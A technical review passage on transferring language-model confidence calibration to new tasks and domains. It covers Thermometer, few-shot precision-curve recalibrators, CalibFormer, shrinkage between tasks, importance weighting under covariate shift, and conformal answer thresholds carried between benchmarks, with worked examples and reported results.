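Suppose a model is badly overconfident on law questions, where its best temperature is 2.8, and less so on biology questions, where its best temperature is 1.5. Someone with labels for fifty such subjects wants to calibrate the model on a new subject that has questions but no labels. They could fit a single temperature on all fifty subjects and apply it to the new one. Or they could train a small model to predict a temperature from a set of questions, using each of the fifty subjects as a training case. Questions about contracts would then get a temperature close to 2.8. Both methods still need labels, but these can come from exams and benchmarks that already have answer keys.

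### Thermometer

Shen and colleagues built such a predictor for multiple-choice questions in 2024 and named it Thermometer.

1. Run the language model on labeled questions from many tasks. For each question, record the logits and the internal features, which are the numbers from which the model computes its logits.
2. Pass each question's features through a small neural network that returns one positive number.
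3. Average these numbers over a batch of questions from one task. If the network returns 1.8, 2.3 and 2.2 for three questions, the task's temperature is 2.1.
4. Divide the logits by that temperature, compute the log loss against the answer key, and adjust the network to reduce it. Repeat with batches from other tasks.
5. For a new task, run the network on its unlabeled questions and average the results.

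With $\phi(x_n)$ for the features of question $n$ and $\psi$ for the network, the temperature and the training loss for one task are

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n)), \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\tau) \;-\; \lambda \ln \text{Gamma}(\hat\tau)$$

The last term is a prior that penalizes implausible temperatures. Shen and colleagues chose a Gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4. Its density is zero at a temperature of 0, peaks at 1 (where recalibration changes nothing) and falls slowly after that, so a temperature of 3 still has 80% of the peak density. The prior's weight, $\lambda$, is only 0.01. Raising it to 1 increased ECE on MMLU from 0.078 to 0.101, but removing the prior made training numerically unstable.

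Thermometer adds about 0.5% to the language model's running time.

### Results on tasks left out of training

Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. They did the same with 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, a large, varied collection of language tasks. They calibrated two models, LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters). The table gives the average ECE over the tasks. The pooled temperature is a single value fitted on every task except the one being tested.

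| | No recalibration | Pooled temperature | Thermometer | Temperature from the task's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

ECE on single MMLU subjects is mostly sampling noise at this level, so log loss shows the differences more clearly. For LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, log loss was 1.760 without recalibration and 1.205 after recalibration with each subject's own labels. The pooled temperature closed 91% of that gap, and Thermometer closed 97%. On BIG-bench, the pooled temperature closed 91% and Thermometer closed 90%. Thermometer had its clearest advantage with FLAN-T5-XL on BIG-bench, where it closed 92% of the gap and the pooled temperature closed 75%.

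Leaving out one MMLU subject at a time is a mild test because the subjects overlap. For example, high school biology is still in the training data when college biology is the test subject. Shen and colleagues also ran a harder test, training on BIG-bench and testing on MMLU, then the reverse. Thermometer reduced ECE in both directions and usually did better than the pooled temperature.

Temperatures predicted from the features of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. A developer can therefore do the training on a small model, which takes much less computing power.

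The number of training tasks matters more than the number of questions in the new task. ECE fell sharply when Shen and colleagues increased the number of training subjects from five to ten, then more slowly up to 56. Using one unlabeled question to set the temperature gave an ECE of 0.081, compared with 0.078 for 128 questions. Someone with labels for a single data set can't learn how the temperature varies between tasks, so they would have to reweight that set's answers to resemble the new questions.

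Thermometer did better than temperature scaling fitted to the new task's own labels when fewer than about 30 were available. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that temperature scaling needs 10 to 50 labels.

For free-text answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "Yes". They trained on six reading-comprehension sets and tested on six others. ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.065, compared with 0.071 for the pooled temperature and 0.029 with labels from the new task. Their grader accepted any answer that shared a word with the reference, so it probably marked many wrong answers correct in both training and testing, which would hide some overconfidence.

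### Predicting a whole curve from 20 questions

The few-shot recalibrator of Li and colleagues, also from 2024, predicts a precision curve instead of a temperature. It is a LLaMA-7B model that takes 20 unlabeled questions and returns the expected precision at ten confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0. Precision at a threshold is the accuracy of all answers whose confidence is above it.

Li and colleagues needed far more training cases than MMLU's 57 subjects, so they made 20,000 artificial slices.

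1. Draw a number of subjects (five on average) and random proportions for mixing them, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
2. Sample labeled questions in these proportions, and compute the language model's true precision curve on them.
3. Give the recalibrator 20 of the questions without labels, and train it to predict that curve.

The training loss is the squared error at the ten thresholds, with errors weighted five times as heavily where the prediction is too high, to make the predictions cautious. If the true precision is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9, the best prediction is 0.85 under ordinary squared error and 0.817 under the weighted version. The weighting raised the share of slices that reached a 90% precision target from 68% to 85%.

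To calibrate single answers, Li and colleagues convert the precision curve $f$ into an accuracy for each confidence bin. If $n(c)$ answers have a confidence above $c$, the accuracy between thresholds $l$ and $r$ is

$$\frac{f(l)\,n(l) - f(r)\,n(r)}{n(l) - n(r)}$$

Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.8, with a predicted precision of 0.85, and 60 of them are above 0.9, with a predicted precision of 0.95. The other 40 answers then have a predicted accuracy of $(85-57)/40 = 0.70$. The subtraction magnifies errors. If the first prediction were 0.82 instead of 0.85, the result would fall by 0.075, to 0.625.

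The table shows average ECE on 2,000 test slices. The pooled curve comes from the training data of all subjects combined, and the last row uses each slice's true curve.

| | PaLM2-Large, XNLI | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Pooled curve | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Few-shot recalibrator | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| True curve | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

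The pooled curve made PaLM2-Large worse calibrated on MMLU but not on XNLI, probably because MMLU slices differ more from one another. The average squared distance between the pooled curve and a slice's true curve was 0.006 on MMLU and 0.001 on XNLI. The recalibrator did better than the pooled curve in all three columns, but the gain on XNLI was small.

The recalibrator meets precision targets more often partly because it is cautious. On MMLU with PaLM2-Large, its threshold met the 90% target in 85% of slices, compared with 64% for the pooled curve. Averaging the subjects' separate curves with equal weight met the target in 78% of slices, but accepted 84% of the correct answers, compared with 80% for the recalibrator.

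These MMLU results also provide little evidence about new subjects, because the test slices were new mixtures of the same 57 subjects used in training. Li and colleagues tested unseen domains only on XNLI, where a domain is one genre in one language. They held out 10 of the 150 domains, and the recalibrator met the 90% target in 74% of slices, compared with 63% for the pooled curve. The training data could still include a held-out domain's genre in other languages.

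### Newer calibrators trained on many tasks

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adapts Thermometer to models that train on their own output. Other recent work has moved away from its design.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents CalibFormer, a network with 0.61 million parameters designed to work on new tasks and new models without retraining. It relies on prompts that contain a few labeled examples of the task. The language model predicts each example's label from the examples before it, which shows how often it is right and how confident it is. CalibFormer uses these predictions to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the final question is correct. It has no access to the text of the questions or the model's internal features.

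Dhar and colleagues trained it on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. The table gives ECE averaged over tasks, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The middle column gives results for the better of two ways to fit a temperature on those same examples.

| | No recalibration | Temperature from the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
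| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

CalibFormer still needs labels from the new task, but only the handful that users of such prompts already have. Its lead over temperature scaling, about 0.02 in every row, is the part of the gain that comes from the other tasks. CalibFormer sometimes made the calibration of already well-calibrated models slightly worse. For Qwen3.5-9B on Amazon reviews, it raised ECE from 0.049 to 0.054.

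Two variants of CalibFormer are relevant to Thermometer's design. Adding embeddings of the question text raised CalibFormer's average ECE from 0.054 to 0.085, and making it output a temperature instead of a confidence raised it to 0.075. The text embeddings probably let the network memorize its training tasks. The evidence against temperatures is weaker, because the Brier score hardly changed (0.384 against 0.381, compared with 0.432 before recalibration). Neither variant directly tests Thermometer, which averages its temperature over a whole task. Dhar and colleagues could not include Thermometer in their comparison because it depends on one language model's internal features and does not clearly apply to labels that are several tokens long.

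Correctness prediction seems to transfer more easily to new models than to new tasks. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a model trained to predict whether several other models' answers are correct. The trained model generalized better to models outside its training data than from MMLU to TriviaQA.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate confidence model alongside the one that answers. After training on mathematics, the confidence model had an ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, compared with 0.176, 0.354 and 0.483 for three alternatives. *Agora* (2026), a system that assigns tasks to AI agents, groups its training tasks by text similarity. It gives a new task the closest group's calibrator, then adjusts that calibrator's slope and shift during use.

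### Combining other tasks with a few labels

When the new task has a few labels, its own estimate can be averaged with what other tasks suggest, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose the best temperatures on other tasks average 2.0 and vary by 0.3 (one standard deviation), and 20 labels from the new task give an estimate of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.6. The combined value weights each number by one over its variance:

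$$\hat T = \frac{2.0/0.3^2 + 3.0/0.6^2}{1/0.3^2 + 1/0.6^2} = \frac{22.2 + 8.3}{11.1 + 2.8} = 2.2$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the average. The standard error of the combined value is 0.27, less than half that of the 20 labels alone. The other tasks provide as much information as 80 labels on the new task, which would also give a standard error of 0.3. With $n$ labels, the new task's own estimate gets a weight of $n/(n+80)$, which is 20% at 20 labels and 80% at 320.

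Shrinkage helps most with parameters that a few labels can't determine. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calibrates a judge's scores separately for each grading rubric, and finds that five human labels leave a rubric's slope almost unconstrained. Treating the rubrics' slopes as draws from a common distribution solves this problem. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) achieves a similar effect by adding a penalty $\lambda(\theta_k - \theta_0)^2$ to the log loss of group $k$, where $\theta_0$ is the parameter fitted on all groups. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 5.6.

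Shrinkage moves the temperature estimate away from the true value when the new task is unlike the others. If the true temperature is 3.5, the estimate of 3.0 from the 20 labels is off by 0.5, but the combined estimate of 2.2 is off by 1.3. An answer with a raw confidence of 0.95 should then get 0.70, but it gets 0.79 with the combined temperature and 0.73 with the labels alone. The mismatch between tasks is hard to detect with 20 labels, because the gap of 1.0 between the label estimate and the prior mean is only 1.5 times its standard error. With 80 labels and the same estimate of 3.0, the gap would be 2.4 times its standard error, which is a reason to doubt the prior.

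Larger mismatches between tasks are easier to spot. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's best temperature jumps from about 1 on ARC-Challenge to almost 9 on TruthfulQA. A prior of 1.0 ± 0.3, based on ordinary exams, would pull an estimate of 8.9 ± 1.8 down to 1.2. But the prior and the estimate are more than four standard errors apart, so it is right to discard the prior.

The width of the prior should be the spread of the true temperatures between tasks, not the standard error of their average. If the true temperatures of 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.06. A prior that narrow would pull a fitted temperature of 3.0 to 2.01, so the labels would have almost no effect. Using the spread of the fitted temperatures would make the prior too wide, because that spread includes sampling error. If each fitted temperature has a standard error of 0.4 and the true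 values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted values have a standard deviation of 0.5.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) tests full pooling, which fits one isotonic map to the labels from many tasks with 20 to 40 labels each. Pooling improves the estimates considerably when a language model's grading errors are similar across tasks. When the errors differ, it can do worse than using each task's labels separately.

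### How similar the new task must be

Even when only the language changes, the benefit of transfer depends heavily on the task. *XDecideBench* (2026) fits one temperature per data set on English questions and applies it to twelve languages. On MASSIVE, a set of short user requests, this lowered the ECE of Qwen3.8-27B from 0.132–0.199 across languages to 0.029–0.088. On XNLI, it lowered the ECE only from 0.134–0.347 to 0.116–0.299.

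Results differ between models too. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Platt and temperature scaling fitted on another domain helped Qwen2.5 and Mistral v0.3 but made no significant difference for Llama 3.1.

If a model is already close to calibrated, a shared temperature may worsen its calibration on some subjects. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that a pooled temperature of 1.108 lowered the overall ECE of a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 0.011 to 0.003, but raised its ECE from 0.002 to 0.011 on medical questions and from 0.015 to 0.031 on financial questions. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B started with a much higher ECE of 0.260 on MMLU, so a roughly correct temperature was almost certain to help it.

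Experiments with probes suggest that the internal features Thermometer uses may not carry over well between different types of task. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. They did little better than chance on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, no matter how many trivia questions they were trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks rely on largely different features, and that combining several probes did not fix the problem. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly unrelated directions for different types of task.

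Transfer works better between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics problems, as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to another data set, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on average.

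Assessing individual answers, as probes must, is harder than estimating the model's typical overconfidence on a task, which is all a temperature requires. Probe failures therefore don't show that Thermometer would fail on the same tasks, but they do suggest that Thermometer's features may carry little information about a new kind of task. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains on the new task's unlabeled questions, with several sampled answers to each, so it doesn't need similar tasks but depends on agreement among the model's answers.

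A researcher can estimate how much worse the predicted temperature gets for a task in a new field by leaving out whole groups of related tasks, such as all the medical subjects in MMLU. Suppose the predictions are typically off by 0.3 when one subject is left out and by 0.9 when its whole group is. The prior for a task in a new field should then be 2.0 ± 0.9. Combining it with the estimate of 3.0 ± 0.6 from 20 labels gives 2.7, instead of the 2.2 that a prior of 2.0 ± 0.3 would give.

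## Can a calibrator be moved to a new domain using only that domain's questions?

Unlabeled questions are enough to move a calibrator if the new domain has the same kinds of questions as the old one, in different proportions. The old domain's labeled answers then get more weight if their questions are more common in the new domain. This reweighting fails on questions unlike any in the old domain, and the weights are hard to estimate for text. In one test on a language model, 100 labeled answers from the new domain worked better than any reweighting of the old ones.

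### The same answers in a different mix

Suppose a researcher has one labeled set of questions, the source domain, and a pile of unlabeled questions from the target domain, where people will use the model. If the model, prompt, sampling settings and grader all stay fixed, the chance of a correct answer to a given question is the same in both domains. Only the frequency of each question changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Accuracy at a given score can still change, because two questions with the same score can differ in difficulty. For example, take the answers with a score of 0.9:

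| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy at score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered correctly | 95% | 60% | |
| Mix in the source | 80% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Mix in the target | 30% | 70% | 0.705 |

A calibrator fitted on the source domain maps a confidence of 0.9 to 0.88, so a user in the target domain would expect 12 errors in 100 such answers but get about 30.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a shift in question difficulty within ARC-Challenge. They set a confidence threshold above which the model answers, aiming for at most 10% of its answers to be wrong. They chose the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed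 the same. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

### Weighting the source answers

Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the frequencies of question $x$ in the source and the target, and $P(y \mid x)$ the probability of correctness label $y$, which is the same in both. A calibrator for the target should minimize the average loss $\ell$ there. Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ turns this into an average over the source:

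$$\sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x,y), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

Importance weighting therefore fits the calibrator on the labeled source answers and multiplies each answer's loss by $w(x)$. In the example, easy questions get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and hard ones 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Of 1,000 source answers with a score of 0.9, 760 easy ones and 120 hard ones are correct, so the weighted accuracy is (760 × 0.375 + 120 × 3.5)/1,000 = 0.705. Weighting raises the best temperature for these answers from 1.10 to 2.52.

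In practice nobody knows the two frequencies, but a classifier can estimate their ratio.

1. Pool equal numbers of source and target questions.
2. Train a classifier to predict which domain each question came from, using its text or the model's internal features.
3. If the classifier gives a question the probability $g$ of coming from the target, set its weight to $g/(1-g)$. A hard question in the example has $g$ = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78, which gives 3.5.

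The classifier must use more than the confidence score. If the weights depended only on the score, every answer at 0.9 would have the same weight and the weighted accuracy would stay at 0.88.

Unequal weights make the labels less informative. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted labels would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

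For the 1,000 labels in the example, this is 1,000,000/2,562.5, or about 390, because the 200 hard answers carry 70% of the weight. The exact figure is nearer 330 because hard answers also have more variable labels. The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. If 5% of source questions and 95% of target questions were hard, 1,000 labels would be worth about 55.

### Known and estimated weights

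Importance weighting for calibration comes from image classification, where experiments show how much the results depend on the quality of the weights. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) made the weights known by mixing two classes of CIFAR-10 images 1 to 4 in the source and 4 to 1 in the target. On the target, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.124 without weights and 0.030 with them, nearly as good as the 0.027 obtained with target labels.

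They then estimated the weights with a classifier on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. The table averages their results over the twelve transfers between styles. Before recalibration, the average ECE was 0.103.

| Average ECE on the target | Source labels, no weights | Source labels, weighted | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
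| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

Weighting helped Platt scaling, which had made calibration worse without it. On average, weighting made no difference to temperature scaling. It improved six of the twelve transfers and worsened the other six.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that weighting improved temperature scaling in one case and worsened it in another. Weighting reduced the ECE from 0.369 to 0.077 for a network moved from USPS to MNIST, two sets of handwritten digits, but raised it from 0.103 to 0.255 for a move from MNIST to photographed house numbers. The estimated weights varied greatly between runs of the same procedure. Park and colleagues think that few MNIST digits resemble the house numbers, so a bad weight estimate for those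 few ruins the fit.

### Why text makes weighting harder

Some target questions may have no counterpart in the source. Suppose a fifth of the target answers at score 0.9 are to questions in a language the source lacks, and the model gets 30% of those right. The true accuracy falls from 0.705 to 0.624, but the weighted estimate stays at 0.705 because no source answer can represent the new questions. With exact weights, a user could detect the problem, because the weights would average 0.8 over the source instead of 1. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common way to stabilize them, hides this difference. A user can still set aside the target questions that the classifier assigns to the target with near certainty.

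A capable classifier that sees the question text can also tell the two domains apart too easily, because question sets differ in length, punctuation and number of answer options. It then gives almost every source question a weight near zero, and the few it misclassifies as target questions determine the calibrator's fit. A classifier that sees only the subject avoids this problem, but it can't detect that the target's biology questions are harder than the source's.

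For images, both 2020 papers use features trained to hide which domain a picture came from. Park and colleagues reduced the ECE on house numbers to 0.086 this way, but the ECE for the move from USPS to MNIST rose from 0.077 to 0.106. If the features hid the domain completely, every weight would be 1 and the correction would have no effect. For text, the features would have to hide style but keep difficulty, and the training described above doesn't ensure that.

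Weighting also corrects only for changes in the questions. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then asked the same ARC questions with a prompt that requested reasoning. Every weight would have been 1 because the questions had not changed, but the error rate among accepted answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. It fell to 6.7% after they chose a new threshold using answers to the new prompt. The same change of prompt lowered the error rate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, so even the direction of the effect depends on the model.

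### Fitting on the target's questions alone

Other researchers did without source answers and looked for a substitute for labels in the target domain. Mozafari, Siqueira Gomes and Gagné (2019) proposed unsupervised temperature scaling in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*. The method counts each image fully towards the class the network predicts and partly towards the others, according to the network's probabilities. It sets these partial weights so that the totals match the known frequency of each class.

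For one network on CIFAR-10, without domain shift, the method reduced log loss from 0.313 to 0.234, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 0.207. On rotated, moved and noisy images, Mozafari and colleagues report Brier scores close to those obtained with labels from the target domain. The method assumes that the class frequencies are the same in both domains. In a multiple-choice test with shuffled options, each letter is correct equally often however accurate the model is, so the frequencies would be of little use for estimating its overconfidence.

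Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, manufacture a labeled set from the unlabeled target images.

1. Blend two target images, 65% of one and 35% of the other.
2. Label the blend with the class that the network predicts for the dominant image.
3. Run the network on the blend. If its prediction differs from the label, the blend counts as an error.
4. Fit an ordinary temperature to many such blends.

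PseudoCal works if the network's real mistakes are mostly on images near the boundary between two classes, since mixing in a little of another image is enough to change those predictions. For one network on Office-Home, the ECE was 0.148 before recalibration, 0.080 with a temperature fitted on source labels, and 0.035 with PseudoCal. The weighting method by Park and colleagues raised it to 0.170, and a temperature fitted on target labels lowered it to 0.020.

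PseudoCal has no direct equivalent for text, because mixing two questions does not produce a meaningful question. Mixing the model's internal representations might work, but the labels would still come from the model. If the model confidently repeats a popular myth, that answer is far from any decision boundary, so the mixed examples would lead the calibrator to treat it as correct. Calibrators fitted to repeated answers have the same problem.

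### Thresholds carried between language-model benchmarks

Salem and colleagues also carried a threshold from one benchmark to another. They took MMLU-Pro as the source and ARC-Challenge as the target and compared four strategies:

- **Source only** chooses the threshold on labeled MMLU-Pro answers.
- **Weighted** does the same after weighting those answers by an estimated density ratio.
- **Target only** uses labeled ARC answers.
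- **Combined** pools the labeled answers from both.

Each strategy had to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. The table gives the share of ARC questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Labeled ARC answers | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| Weighted | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
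| Target only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Combined | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

A threshold calibrated on half of ARC, nearly 600 questions, let the model answer 69.5% of questions. Weighting closed less than a quarter of the gap between 28.8% and 69.5%. This is a hard case for weighting because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and ARC questions have four, so no source question has exactly the same format as a target question.

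Salem and colleagues report only how many questions the model answered in this test, not how many it got wrong. The transferred threshold was probably safe, because the source was harder than the target. This made the threshold stricter than ARC's own, so it accepted only the most confident answers. Moving a threshold from easier to harder questions is dangerous. When they chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B on easy ARC questions and applied it to hard ones, with difficulty defined by another model, 23.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

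No ARC answers from Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B passed the threshold set on MMLU-Pro. Salem and colleagues suggest that these models' scores shift more between the two benchmarks. A simpler explanation is that there was no usable threshold to carry over. Both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and even with a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, they answered almost none of that benchmark's questions.

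The second transfer, from Natural Questions (short factual questions from web searches) to TriviaQA, also produced no answers under any strategy. Even the target-only strategy, which involves no transfer, failed with 500 labeled TriviaQA answers. This shows that no threshold on TriviaQA could meet the 10% limit with these scores and labels. The test is therefore weak evidence for Salem and colleagues' conclusion that thresholds can't move between such data sets.

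Grading errors may have contributed, because a grader that rejects one in ten correct answers makes a 10% limit almost unreachable. In another of their experiments, randomly flipping 10% of the ARC labels cut the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 84.9% to 8.5%.

### When a few target labels are better

In the ARC test, weighting did better than the target-only strategy with 50 target labels and much worse with 100. Proving a 10% limit on the error rate takes at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, so the target-only strategy could not succeed with 25 labels, however good the model was. Estimating a calibration curve has no such minimum.

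A rough rule for one score compares the errors of the two estimates. Let $m$ be the true target accuracy, $b$ the bias left by wrong weights, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ the effective sample size. A random sample of $n$ labeled target answers is more accurate than weighting when

$$n > \frac{m(1-m)}{b^2 + m(1-m)/n_{\text{eff}}}$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.705 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 390. With perfect weights, the target sample needs more than 390 labels to give the better estimate. If the weights leave a bias of 0.02, it needs about 220. If the classifier estimates that 50% of target questions are hard when 70% are, the weighted accuracy becomes 0.775, which is 0.07 too high, and about 40 target labels are enough. More source labels would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise this threshold only from 40 to 42.

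The bias can't be measured without target labels, so even someone who prefers weighting has to grade some answers. Those labels can also improve the weighted estimate if each source of information counts in proportion to its precision, as when temperatures are shrunk between tasks. Simple pooling does not do this. With 500 ARC labels, the combined strategy let Llama answer only 41.7% of the questions, compared with 70.4% for the ARC labels alone, probably because the pool contained more MMLU-Pro answers than ARC ones.
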